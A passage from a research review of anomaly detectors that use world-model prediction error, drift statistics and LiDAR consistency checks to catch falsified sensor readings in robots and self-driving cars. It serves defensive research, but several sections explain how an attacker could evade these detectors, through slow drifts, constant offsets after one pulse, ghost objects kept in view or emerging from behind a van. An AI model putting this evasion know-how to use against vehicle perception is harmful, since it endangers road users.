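Most of these experiments changed the environment without tampering with the sensors. Gravity actually increased, the motors slowed down, and the simulator moved the block. For the crane tests, Beddow and colleagues deliberately left out of their dataset any runs in which a sensor was blocked or the payload was outside the camera's view.

This difference affects how long the residual stays high. If a motor is weak, the model's dynamics are wrong until the fault ends, and new errors appear whenever the motor moves. But a constant false offset can disappear from the residual after one step. Tests with faults like the weak motor may therefore make a detector look better at catching falsified observations than it is. All of these changes were also large or sudden, unlike a slow drift.

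An object that really jumps is a closer match to a falsified observation. The first frame after a block moves from left to right can be identical to a false frame that shows the block on the right, so both cause the same surprise. The two cases differ afterwards, because a block that really moved responds when the agent pushes it. At a false position the agent pushes against empty space, so the attacker has to keep drawing a block that reacts convincingly.

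Researchers were already using predicted frames against tampering in 2017. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, protected agents that play five Atari games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. The attacker could change each pixel by only about 0.3% of its range, and chose the changes to make the agent's policy pick a wrong action. Such changes would probably be lost among ordinary errors in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, so Lin and colleagues compared actions instead:

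1. A prediction model forecasts the current frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. The policy computes its action probabilities twice, once for the predicted frame and once for the frame that arrived.
3. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and fires if the total passes a threshold.

They attacked half of the frames at random, using three attack methods. In all five games, the detector compared well with three alternatives that examined one frame at a time, and it could still identify attacks that lasted 200 frames. Comparing actions avoids false alarms from prediction errors in irrelevant parts of the image, as long as the action stays the same. A planning agent could do something similar by planning from both the predicted and the received state, although this would roughly double its planning time.

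Lin and colleagues counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, because including failed attempts could have exaggerated the detector's accuracy. However, they assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. Their method depends on this assumption because it predicts from earlier frames, which may also be false. Changes designed to fool the policy have little effect on a separate prediction network, but an attacker who knew about that network could design changes that fool both.

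In *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, Khan tested a wider range of alterations on real video. He trained a version of LeWorldModel on about 31,000 frames from a farm robot's camera, then altered held-out clips in one of four ways: an abrupt jump to another place, reversed playback, a sudden change in brightness, or swapped colours. Surprise classified 78.7% of clips correctly as altered or unaltered, and 87.5% on simulated footage from other robots and environments. These alterations were all crude, so the errors on about a fifth of the farm clips suggest that the alarm would be unreliable on its own.

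Surprise also responded strongly to changes in appearance. On the farm clips, a brightness jump raised it by 0.114 on average, compared with 0.067 across all four alterations. Khan trained a second version that used depth images to learn the geometry of a scene. In this version, the overall rise was 0.120, and the rise for brightness jumps was 0.247. Reacting to brightness helps if an attacker has tampered with the exposure, but it can also cause false alarms when a cloud moves away from the sun.

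### Large errors when nothing is wrong

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, by Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, presents the strongest challenge to treating prediction error as an alarm. Their main experiment tested V-JEPA 2, a large video model that predicts latent states, on computer-generated videos of a ball falling toward a platform. The platform was either solid or had a gap below the ball, and the ball either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling. Each outcome is normal with one platform but impossible with the other, since a ball can't stop in midair over a gap or fall through a solid platform.

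This design separates what the ball does from whether physics allows it. The ball follows the same path when it stops on the platform as when it stops in mid-air. If prediction error measured physical impossibility, stopping would cause a larger error than falling over the gap, and a smaller error than falling when the platform is solid.

Hristov and colleagues rendered 256 versions of the scene, with different balls, camera positions and colours. The model received the first second of each and predicted the next three. On average, its error was larger when the ball stopped than when it fell, by 0.0069 over the gap, where stopping is impossible, and by 0.0067 on the solid platform, where falling is impossible. The impossible event therefore had the higher error only over the gap. Both differences are small compared with the errors themselves, which were around 0.49, but they were consistent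 enough to rule out chance.

The two videos were identical up to that point, so the model made the same prediction for both. The error therefore shows which outcome was closer to that prediction, and falling was closer whether or not there was something to land on.

Hristov and colleagues then chose a single alarm threshold, using 24 separate versions of the scene that included both normal and impossible events. They applied it unchanged to the main set:

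| Platform | Normal clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| With a gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Both | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal clips that pass, so guessing gives 50%. The detector's combined figure is 53.9%, but it works fairly well in one setting and is worse than guessing in the other.

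Setting the alarm's threshold on clean data, as designers normally do, would not solve this problem. A threshold high enough to accept normal landings on the solid platform would prevent most of the false alarms, but it would also miss most of the impossible falls through the platform, because their error was even lower. The AUROC on the solid platform was 0.08, which means that a normal clip had a higher error than an impossible one about 92% of the time. Flagging low errors instead of high ones would help on the solid platform but fail over the gap.

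In another experiment, Hristov and colleagues tested a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 on 192 videos of objects colliding, toppling or moving through water. They replaced stretches of 16 frames with a single frame repeated 16 times. On average, the frozen versions caused larger errors than the originals, even though a still image ought to be easy to predict. In a typical video, 84% of the original stretches had errors no higher than those of their frozen versions. This could help to catch a camera feed stuck on one image, but a robot standing still also receives almost identical frames.

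Changing the colours of a whole clip, or darkening it, lowered the error by about 0.003, while comparable clips scored around 0.6. An attacker could gain little from an effect that small, but it shows that an altered video can produce a lower error than the original. In this experiment the model's encoder processed all 16 frames together, including the ones the model was meant to predict, so the results are weaker evidence about a real alarm than those of the ball experiment.

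Hristov and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM (a relative of DINO-WM with the same encoder). These world models predict the results of actions, so they are closer to what a planning agent uses. The researchers kept the observed frame the same and gave each model either the action that had produced it or the opposite action. The opposite action raised the error in all three models. This helps detection because it means the error reflects whether an observation fits what the agent has just done. Old footage of the same room, recorded while the agent was doing something else, should therefore raise the error too.

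Colour also had a large effect. On Push-T, Hristov and colleagues compared colour shifts with wrong actions that changed the picture by about the same amount. The colour shift raised DINO-WM's error about 16 times as much as the wrong action did, and JEPA-WM's about six times as much. LeWorldModel's error also rose more with the colour shift. In 233 of 256 episodes, turning the block blue, the agent's colour, raised LeWorldModel's error more than an equally large change to orange.

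This seems to conflict with the finding by Maes and colleagues that colour changes had no significant effect on LeWorldModel. But a non-significant result does not rule out an effect, and the two tests used different colour changes. Maes and colleagues also compared recolouring with a jump to a random position, which often changes the scene drastically. A falsified position may be much closer to the truth. In a pilot with V-JEPA 2, Hristov and colleagues raised an object by a quarter or half of its diameter and found no clear difference between the prediction error from raising it and the error from recolouring it. The pilot had only eight scenes, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

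A detector's scores can drift as an episode goes on, which can distort a test. Mittag and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the evaluators compared normal and anomalous steps from the same point in an episode. Most of its apparent skill had come from this drift. For the same reason, a threshold set with data from the beginning of a task could cause false alarms near the end.

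The ball experiment is a harsher test than most planning agents would face. V-JEPA 2 had to predict three seconds ahead without any new frames, whereas an agent that checks its predictions one step at a time sees the ball reach the platform before it has to predict what happens next. An alarm for falsified observations also only has to detect that an observation differs from the truth by more than the model's usual error, which doesn't require recognising impossible physics. Hristov and colleagues tested one kind of scene and did not try to estimate the limits of anomaly detection in general.

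A single error threshold can fail for an agent that moves around, because the normal error in one situation can be higher than the error that a falsification causes in another. Calibrating a separate threshold for each situation would help, but the agent has to know which situation it is in. If it learns this from the camera it is checking, an attacker may be able to choose the threshold by faking the surroundings.

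### Looking at where the surprise occurs

A single error score for a whole image or video can hide a local change. If an attacker moves one small object, most of the image still matches the prediction, and averaging dilutes the difference. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured this effect in V-JEPA models using pairs of videos that were identical except for a physically impossible event in one. For each pair, they marked when and where the two videos differed, and they computed the error both for those parts alone and for the whole scene.

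Measuring prediction error only in the marked area often gave a different answer from averaging it over the whole scene. For an early version of a model trained on video from cameras worn by young children, the two methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs of possible and impossible videos (28.7%). In one pair, the error in the marked area was clearly higher for the impossible video (by 0.069), but averaging over the whole scene reversed the result. In another pair, the whole-scene error was correctly higher for the impossible video, but only because of unrelated errors in the background. The error in the marked area was lower for the impossible video.

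Measuring prediction error in the right place didn't make this model accurate. It identified the impossible video in 71 of the 150 pairs with the local score and in 66 with the whole-scene score, both slightly worse than guessing. Results for other models were mixed. On tests of whether objects move continuously, local scoring raised the accuracy of a large V-JEPA model from about 68% to 73% but reduced that of a small one from about 80% to 54%. On tests of whether a moving object keeps its direction, all four models scored below 50% with either method.

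These results answer only part of the challenge from the ball experiment. Local scoring leaves out background errors, so it can reveal a change that averaging would hide. It does not help if the model's prediction is wrong where the event happens, and in the ball experiment the outcomes differed mainly in the position of the ball. Xu and Cai found a similar case, in which the impossible video caused a smaller error than the normal one even in the marked area. They suspect that the moving object in the normal video was harder to predict, but have not tested this.

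Unlike Xu and Cai, an agent also has no second video in which everything is normal and does not know in advance where a falsification will appear. It would have to monitor the whole image, which increases false alarms. Xu and Cai's models divide an image into 14 × 14 patches, or 196 in total. If each patch had a false-alarm rate of 0.27% and the patches were independent, at least one would give a false alarm on 41% of clean steps. To bring the total back down to 0.27%, each patch would need a rate of about 0.0014%, which requires a higher threshold. The real increase in false alarms would be smaller because errors in neighbouring patches tend to rise together.

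This trade-off can be worth it for small falsifications, because a change confined to one patch may be large there but almost disappear in the average. A designer can also limit the search to the parts of the image that matter for the current plan, such as the space in front of the robot. The approach requires a model that makes a separate prediction for each part of the image. LeWorldModel cannot do this, because it compresses every frame into one latent state. For agents with many sensors, the equivalent is to monitor each reading individually.

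### What a high residual can mean

High prediction error can have at least four causes: a weak model, an unfamiliar scene, a changed world or a false input. Each tends to produce a somewhat different pattern of errors, which an agent can use to decide what to check first.

A weak model makes the same errors repeatedly in ordinary conditions. The real quadcopter's vertical speed lagged behind its forecast throughout the flight, and V-JEPA 2 had a high error whenever a ball landed on a solid platform. A designer can find many of these errors in clean recordings and either retrain the model or raise the threshold in those situations, though a higher threshold lets an attacker falsify more without being detected. Domberg and Schildbach used prediction errors to find flipped coordinate axes and delays in sensor readings while moving their drone controller from simulation to hardware.

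An unfamiliar scene causes prediction errors because the training data contained too few examples like it. Beddow and colleagues warn that a robot moving onto a new type of terrain could trigger false alarms even though the robot and its sensors are working properly. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can reveal that a scene is unfamiliar, but it does not rule out an attack, because a false image can also show something unfamiliar.

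If the world has changed, the errors tend to depend on what the agent does. A weak motor causes errors mostly when the agent uses it, so the agent can test this explanation by repeating a harmless movement. An estimate of the machine's physical properties, like the one in the crane study, can then point to the part that has changed. Errors from a single outside event, such as a collision, don't depend on the agent's actions in this way.

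That makes a collision especially hard to tell from a false input. The broomstick caused a brief peak in the error, which disappeared once the drone had recovered. Someone who suddenly shifted the drone's position reading and then held the offset constant could cause a similar peak, and the error could return to normal while the reading was still wrong. The drone should rely on its sensors after a collision, like the car braking on ice, but not after a false input. The size and duration of the error may not be enough to show which has happened, so the drone needs information that the attacker has not altered, such as a reading from a different kind of sensor.

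## Which false readings go unnoticed because they change slowly or persist?

An attacker can avoid a spike in the residual by building up a false offset gradually, or accept one spike and then leave the offset in place. Sensors can fail in the same ways without an attacker, for example when a lens fogs up or a calibration drifts. Prediction error is worse at detecting these false readings than at detecting sudden jumps, although one recent study overstates how badly it performs.

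### Offsets that disappear after a pulse

Because the residual contains only b[t+1] − J b[t], a constant offset can vanish from it after one step. Nyberg's *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems* covers the general case for linear systems. A constant fault is strongly detectable if some residual is unaffected by disturbances but stays nonzero while the fault lasts. A weakly detectable fault causes only a short pulse in the residual. Whether a fault is strongly detectable depends on the system and its sensors, so a better linear filter cannot make a weakly detectable fault strongly detectable.

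Faults often become weakly detectable when the system contains an integration, meaning that one quantity accumulates another, as position accumulates speed. The lane robot from the earlier example is such a system. Nyberg also gives an example without an integration, in which two outputs respond identically to the controls and to disturbances, so an engineer would monitor the difference between them. The fault shifts the two outputs differently at first but eventually by the same amount, so the difference returns to zero. Someone who can shift two redundant sensors equally also leaves their difference at zero.

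The attacker can also flatten the pulse by spreading it over time. In the lane example, a drift of 2 cm per step takes 100 steps to reach 2 m, and its average residual is only 0.28 standard deviations. Averaging all 100 residuals would still reveal the drift, because their mean would be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. At a quarter of the speed, the drift takes 400 steps and the mean is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. A slower drift to the same offset therefore leaves less total evidence, even for a detector that uses every reading.

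### How fast a drift has to be

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured how fast readings must drift before a detector fires. The experiments used four walking or running robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. A trained policy chose each robot's actions directly, without planning. Hong separately trained a small network to predict the next state and used its squared prediction error as the alarm signal.

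Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. After 300 clean steps, Hong added a false offset to the velocity readings that grew by ε at every step. The 16 values of ε ranged from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 episodes for each combination of robot, detector and drift. There were three families of detector:

- A z-score detector smooths the error and fires once it has stayed far enough above its clean average for a set number of steps.
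- A variance detector fires when the error varies too much over the last 50 steps.
- A percentile detector compares unsmoothed errors with the 95th or 99th percentile of clean ones.

In all three families, the detection rate rose steeply from near 0% to near 100% as the drift got faster. For HalfCheetah, the threshold drift speed was between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step, depending on the z-score detector's settings. Doubling the required z-score multiplied the threshold speed by about 1.35 for HalfCheetah and 2.5 for Ant, so a designer cannot assume that a detector tuned on one robot will be equally sensitive on another.

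The drift threshold may depend largely on episode length, although Hong interprets drift below it as normal variation to the detector. If a detector needs an offset of size B before it fires, a drift of ε per step reaches that size after B/ε steps, so the slowest drift it can detect in 700 steps is B/700 per step. HalfCheetah's thresholds correspond to final offsets of about 0.2 to 2.8. Hong did not vary episode length, but if this explanation is right, ten times as many drifting steps would lower the threshold tenfold, and a drift that went unnoticed would have been detected in a long enough episode.

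This explanation assumes that a larger offset causes a larger prediction error, which is true when the model does not carry the offset forward into its next prediction. The explanation does not apply to the lane robot, where even a large offset can leave a small prediction error if the offset grew slowly enough.

The threshold barely changed with the size of the world model. Hong compared networks with 128, 512 and 1,024 units per hidden layer. HalfCheetah's normal squared error fell from 0.254 to 0.163, then 0.145, but the detection curves stayed essentially the same. Hong attributes this to the z-score, which measures errors relative to their normal spread. A better model makes smaller errors that also vary less, so dividing by the spread cancels the improvement.

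That explanation works only if the better model also shrinks the error caused by the drift. If that error stayed the same, the better model should make drift easier to detect, but only slightly. A fall in squared error from 0.254 to 0.145 would lower the smallest detectable offset by only about a quarter, and a test with 16 drift rates across a 5,000-fold range could easily miss that. The experiment shows that a moderately better model did not help noticeably, but it gives little evidence about what a much better one would do.

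In Mittag and colleagues' tests on a simulated moon lander, a gradual change was harder to detect than a sudden one, but still detectable. They changed the lander's actual dynamics, rather than falsifying its readings, either all at once or over 200 steps. PEDM, the ensemble detector, had an AUROC of 0.79 for the sudden change and 0.73 for the gradual one. Using a single network's prediction error gave AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.63.

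### A baseline that moves with the drift

Drift detection also depends on what the detector treats as normal. On Walker2d, Hong's detectors fired in 12–44% of episodes with almost no drift, and CUSUM had a false-positive rate above 95% with no drift. Hong concludes that CUSUM is unsuitable because a learned model's errors change over an episode even when nothing is wrong. A designer could prevent most of these false alarms by raising CUSUM's threshold until clean runs pass, but it would then miss smaller drifts.

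Mittag and colleagues found that, even in entirely clean episodes, eight of their 15 detectors gave the last two thirds significantly different scores from the first third. The eight included PEDM and CUSUM, but not the plain error of a single network, which is the closest to Hong's signal.

One solution is to use a moving baseline. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) ran CUSUM on the prediction loss of a DreamerV3 agent that was still learning. The method compares each new loss with the mean and standard deviation of roughly the last 100 logged values, so gradual changes from learning do not accumulate. When Yang doubled gravity in a simulated walking task, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later in all three runs, with no false alarm beforehand.

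The moving baseline also hides slow falsification. Suppose the loss rises by a tenth of a standard deviation over every 100 logged values. Each new value is then only about 0.05 standard deviations above the recent average, even after the loss has risen by ten standard deviations in total. Yang designed the detector for abrupt changes and leaves gradual drift to future work. An agent could keep a second, fixed baseline from trusted recordings, which would reveal the total rise. The agent would need a separate fixed baseline for each stage of a task to avoid the false alarms that Yang's method was meant to prevent.

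### Falling before the alarm

In Hopper, detectors can miss a drift that is too fast as well as one that is too slow. At ε = 0.05, several times the measured thresholds of 0.007 to 0.012, the robot fell before any detector fired. The fall came on average 25 steps after the drift began, when the velocity offset had reached only about 1.25. At still higher rates, the error grew quickly enough to trigger an alarm before the fall.

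Early falls may also explain why Hopper had the highest threshold of the four robots even though its world model had the lowest normal error. If a robot falls after 70 steps instead of 700, the drift must be ten times as fast to reach the same offset.

Hong calls this a failure that internal monitoring cannot catch, because the detectors needed about 50 steps of data after the drift began. Some of that delay comes from the detectors' design. The variance detector, for example, calculates each score over 50 steps and waits for five high scores in a row. A detector with less averaging might fire sooner, but it would also give more false alarms. The policy was also fragile, since Hopper fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift. The result therefore may not apply to every detector or every one-legged robot, but it does show why a designer should measure how long the agent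 can act safely on false readings and compare that with the detector's delay.

### Readings that oscillate

Hong also replaced the steady drift with a sine wave that repeated every 100 steps. None of the detectors responded to it on any robot, even at the highest intensity. Hong concludes that a world model fundamentally cannot detect periodic drift because positive and negative offsets cancel over each cycle and leave no information in the prediction error.

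The experiment does not support that conclusion, partly because the two kinds of drift had very different sizes. The steady drift grows to 700ε by the end of an episode, while the sine wave never exceeds ε. In Hong's closest comparison, which used HalfCheetah with ε = 0.01, the steady drift reached 7 and the sine wave stayed within 0.01. The steady drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times its normal level, while the sine wave left it at 0.8 times. But the square of 0.01 is 0.0001, which would be too small to notice against a normal squared error of 0.163, whatever the shape of the drift.

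The cancellation argument also fails for squared errors, because offsets of +0.5 and −0.5 can both increase the squared error, and the increases add up. If the lane robot's position reading swings 1 m to either side of the truth every 100 steps, the Kalman filter follows most of this slow swing, so the residual swings by only 12.5 cm either way, or 0.88 standard deviations. The signed residuals average to zero over a full cycle, but q, the squared residual divided by the residual's normal variance, averages 1.39 instead of 1. Over 700 steps, the sum of q is about 273 higher than normal, which is seven times its usual standard deviation. A windowed test would detect this swing, but a three-sigma test on single steps rarely would.

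Engineers use residuals to find periodic faults. The Airbus A380's flight computers predict the position of each control surface from a model of its actuator and compare it with the measured position. They separate the residual into frequency bands and count how often it crosses a threshold in alternating directions. This works because the computers keep the sign of the residual, which Hong's squared error discards.

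Hong's result is still puzzling at the highest intensity, where the sine wave reached 0.5. On Ant, the detectors' thresholds for steady drift correspond to final offsets between 0.07 and 0.7, so some detectors responded to steady offsets smaller than the largest periodic one. False alarms may have lowered the smallest threshold, which was also the slowest drift tested. On Walker2d, detectors that fired in at least 12% of episodes with almost no drift should also have fired in some episodes with a sine wave, if Hong counted both in the same way. A fairer test would stop the steady drift at the sine wave's maximum and report false alarms alongside both results. The experiment shows that these detectors missed small, slow oscillations, but it doesn't explain why they missed larger ones.

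### Noise that keeps its size but becomes correlated

A falsification can persist without growing or repeating. Dust on a lens, for example, causes similar errors in consecutive frames. Many tests don't cover such errors because they add fresh random noise at every step, so Nasvytis and colleagues introduced tests with time-correlated noise. They trained agents in environments with uncorrelated noise. Then, at a random point in each test episode, they made each noise value depend on the value one or two steps earlier. They kept the noise level constant so that a detector could not succeed just by noticing more noise.

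The simplest test shows why prediction error misses noise that becomes correlated over time. The environment never changes, and each observation is only a noise value. At first, successive values are unrelated, so the best prediction is always their average, and the error is the size of the noise. The noise then becomes correlated but stays as large as before, so a model trained on the uncorrelated noise makes errors of the same size. PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 and 0.50 for the two kinds of correlation, no better than guessing.

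Successive residuals are now correlated, which is evidence of the change, but PEDM misses it because it scores each transition separately. Nasvytis and colleagues built DEXTER, a detector that examines the last ten observations from each sensor. It calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest, a set of random decision trees, then measures how few splits separate these statistics from normal ones. DEXTER had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83 in the simplest test, and a CUSUM version took 20 to 28 steps on average to raise an alarm.

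They also added the noise to observations in three control tasks, at three strengths. DEXTER beat PEDM and two statistical detectors in 17 of the 18 cases, though not always by enough to be useful. On a simulated robot arm, it scored only 0.60 to 0.63 when the noise was correlated with its value two steps earlier.

*DEEDEE* achieved similar results with far less computation. It keeps the isolation forests but replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics with two for each sensor: the average of the last ten readings, and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the other nine. Training took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. In 24 tests with correlated noise, it had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 and than PEDM in 23. The text of *DEEDEE* reports that it beat PEDM in all 24 tests, but its table includes one loss, with an AUROC of 0.82 to PEDM's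 0.87.

The developers do not know why the method detects correlated noise without measuring correlation. One possible explanation is that correlation affects both of its statistics, the average and the similarity score. Uncorrelated noise largely cancels over ten readings, so their average varies about a third as much as a single reading. If each reading has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, the average varies 92% as much as a single reading. Correlated readings also lie closer together, which raises the similarity score.

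The advantage disappears when the robot's dynamics change abruptly. These AUROCs, which *DEEDEE* reports, come from a pole-balancing task and the robot arm:

| Change | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: medium observation noise, 1-step correlation | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Arm: medium observation noise, 1-step correlation | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Arm: medium observation noise, 2-step correlation | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
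| Arm: severe noise in the actions | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Arm: severe outside force | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

A sudden force produces a transition that the world model did not predict, even if every reading before and after it looks ordinary. A detector that examines only recent readings may miss it. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining this kind of detector with one based on prediction errors.

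### Whether to replace the residual or add to it

Another way to improve on plain prediction error is to add a backward model. Mittag and colleagues' detector, ACTI, pairs a forward network with a second network that predicts the current state from the next state and the same action. It then compares the likelihoods that the two networks assign to each transition. This was meant to flag transitions that are surprising in only one direction, without flagging those that are hard to predict in both.

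The backward network was unnecessary. Without it, the AUROC was 0.002 higher, which is not a significant difference, and the alarm came about two steps sooner. Most of the benefit came from the averaging described earlier, with smaller gains from calibration and from accounting for the agent's action. For the weakest anomalies, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for PEDM and 0.78 for DEXTER. Since Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version, their results support improving how the world model's residual is processed rather than replacing it. But all four anomalies in that comparison began abruptly, so it does not show which detector is best for slow drift.

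A detector that ignores the agent's actions can miss delayed observations. In one of Mittag and colleagues' tests on the moon lander, each reading was a genuine one from up to ten steps earlier. The sequence of readings looks normal, apart from the jump when the delay starts, but it no longer matches what the agent is doing. Only a detector that uses the actions can check for this mismatch directly. DEXTER's AUROC was 0.51, while the error of a single forward network reached 0.69. That is still weak, and *OOD-RL-Bench* also lists delay among the anomalies that remain difficult to detect.

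A planning agent can therefore keep using its residual and also monitor both the readings and the residuals over time. It could apply DEXTER's or DEEDEE's statistics to the signed residuals, although none of these studies tests this. This would be a natural combination because the world model would first remove the changes that the agent's own actions explain.

Even this combination has a weakness when the agent controls the quantity that the attacker falsifies. Suppose the lane robot's reading drifts to the right by 2 cm per step, and the robot steers left at each step by its full estimated distance from the centre. Its readings then average about 4 cm from the centre, well within the usual noise, and the residual averages the same 4 cm. After ten seconds the robot is almost 2 m left of where it should be, but the average of its last ten position readings still looks normal.

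## Do checks on motion and physics expose spoofed objects and positions?

The lane robot misses a slow drift partly because it has only one sensor. A self-driving car has many more, and its software turns their data into a list of objects and a position on a map. Physics limits which objects and positions are plausible. A solid car blocks laser light. A car that is 8 m ahead now was somewhere nearby a tenth of a second ago, and it moves like a car rather than a pedestrian. If a vehicle's gyroscope registers a left turn, the vehicle has not driven straight. Engineers have built alarms based on each of these facts. The alarms catch many crude forgeries, but few of their designers have tested them against forgeries sustained over time.

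### Laser light and solid objects

A real car blocks the LiDAR pulses that hit it, so no pulses return from the space directly behind it, which is called its shadow. In demonstrated attacks, a ghost car consists of at most about 200 injected points, so many genuine pulses pass through it and return from the road behind.

Sun, Cao and colleagues built CARLO (2020) on this principle. For each detected object, it measures how much of the wedge of space running from the sensor through the object is open and how much is hidden. Shadow-Catcher (2021) examines the object's shadow instead. LOP (2023) compares the density of an object's points with its distance, since a nearby car should return more points than a distant one. Each check needs only one frame, and a spoofed object that stays in view can violate the expected geometry in every frame.

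The accuracy of these checks is less certain. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, cite detection rates of 94.5% for CARLO and 94% for Shadow-Catcher. But when Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, ran CARLO on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, it flagged 48–54% of the attacked frames and 47–48% of the clean ones, which is little better than chance. They attribute this to the boxes that detection software draws around objects. A loose box includes some empty space, so pulses can pass through it even when the car inside is real.

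### Comparing detected objects with a forecast

You and colleagues added a check on each object's history. Their method, 3D-TC2, is a close relative of the world-model residual, because it forecasts where objects should be and compares the forecast with what the car detects:

1. A network called MotionNet takes the preceding LiDAR frames, 20 by default, and forecasts a bird's-eye grid of the current moment. It labels each cell as vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other or background.
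2. An object detector processes the frame that actually arrived and draws a labelled 3D box around each object.
3. The software flattens the boxes and lays them over the grid.
4. It counts the labels of the cells inside each box. If the most common label differs from the detector's, it flags the object as a possible ghost.

If a ghost car first appears in the current frame, MotionNet should forecast background where the detector reports a car, because it predicts only from past frames. It does not use the self-driving car's actions, so it is a simpler predictor than a planning agent's world model.

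You et al. tested 3D-TC2 on 362 frames from ten drives in nuScenes. They inserted a fake car about 8 m ahead of the vehicle in each frame and used two object detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. PointPillars detected 353 of the fake cars as real, and 3D-TC2 flagged 348 of those, or 98.6%. With SECOND, it flagged 343 of 349, or 98.3%. Recall, which they describe as measuring how well the method identifies both spoofed and genuine objects, was about 92% for each detector. The whole process took about 24 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for a moving car.

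The method did much worse on fake pedestrians, flagging only 57% with PointPillars and 47% with SECOND. You et al. attribute this to MotionNet, which classifies only about 77% of pedestrians and 19% of cyclists correctly. Those errors explain why the check might reject real pedestrians, but it is less clear why fake ones passed, because a forecast of empty road should contradict them however badly MotionNet recognises people.

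The 95% detection rate for fake cyclists with PointPillars is also less impressive than it looks, because a majority vote would reject most genuine cyclists too. In clean recordings, cells forecast as "bike" filled less than 10% of the area inside cyclists' boxes.

ADoPT, a method from Cho and colleagues, looks for fake objects without using boxes or labels. It estimates how each LiDAR point is moving, constraining neighbouring points to move together. It uses these motions to shift the points from the last ten frames to where they should be now, then overlays the new frame and groups all the points into clusters. ADoPT discards any cluster that contains points from earlier frames, since that object has been seen before, and treats a cluster made up entirely of new points as a possible fake object.

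On fake objects of up to 200 points, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Clean frames flagged | Fake cars caught | Fake cyclists caught | Fake pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

For fake cars made of at most 64 points, ADoPT caught 85.4% and flagged 9.3% of clean frames. These rates use clustering thresholds that Cho and colleagues chose separately for each of the two kinds of attack, to best balance detections and false alarms. A defender would not know which attack to tune for, so the rates are probably optimistic. ADoPT also takes 2.1 seconds per frame, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 42 m. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds but keeps only about 87% of the accuracy.

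### Ghosts that stay in view

Both teams inserted each fake object into a single frame. You and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the detection works, but such an attacker would keep the object there in later frames. MotionNet forecasts from about one second of past frames. After that second, the fake object is part of the history, and the forecast may include it. The alarm would then be a short pulse, like the one from a constant offset. You and colleagues left this attack to future work.

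An attacker might avoid even the first alarm by making the ghost first appear far away, where real cars come into range, then moving it closer. Zhang and colleagues explain that consistency checks can still succeed because many attackers cannot place an error precisely or maintain it from frame to frame.

Cho and colleagues suggest deleting suspicious points immediately, so that no points from a ghost object are carried over to later frames. But ADoPT accepts any cluster that contains points from earlier frames, so a single missed frame could be enough for it to accept the ghost from then on. If ADoPT detects the ghost in 97.2% of frames, with each frame independent of the others, the first miss at 10 frames per second comes after 3.6 seconds on average. At a detection rate of 85.4%, it comes after 0.7 seconds.

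PhyScout (2024) also uses consistency across space and time to detect sensor spoofing. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) presents STTrust, which applies the idea to cars that share what they perceive. STTrust first checks whether the vehicles' reports agree within a frame. It then corrects for motion and compares each frame with evidence from earlier frames and from the other vehicles. This comparison is meant to catch attackers who falsify areas that the receiving car cannot see directly, where agreement within one frame is weak evidence.

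### Genuine objects that appear suddenly

A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van also has no history in earlier LiDAR scans, because the van hid her. 3D-TC2 would forecast background where she is now standing, and ADoPT would find a cluster of entirely new points, so either method could flag her as a spoofed object.

Neither team measured false alarms on such people separately, but the overall rates are already high. At 10 frames per second, flagging 4.5% of clean frames means a false alarm about every two seconds, and flagging 20% means about two per second. The alarms would probably come in bursts, because neighbouring frames are similar. If 3D-TC2's recall means that about 8% of genuine cars fail the check, a frame with three cars has a 22% chance of a false alarm, which is close to the rate Cho and colleagues measured.

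There isn't always time to wait for more evidence. If the pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, the car reaches her in one second, which is the length of history that either method uses. Deleting suspicious points could be worse, because if the software deletes her from the record each time it flags her, she never builds up a history and it may keep flagging her until the car hits her.

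Checking where an object first appears could help distinguish real objects from spoofed ones. A real pedestrian may step out from behind a van, while a carelessly placed spoofed object appears on open road that the sensor had just measured as empty. An alarm that fires only for objects appearing in visible, empty space would avoid flagging many real ones. However, an attacker could make the spoofed object emerge from behind the van too.

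### Objects that move unlike their label

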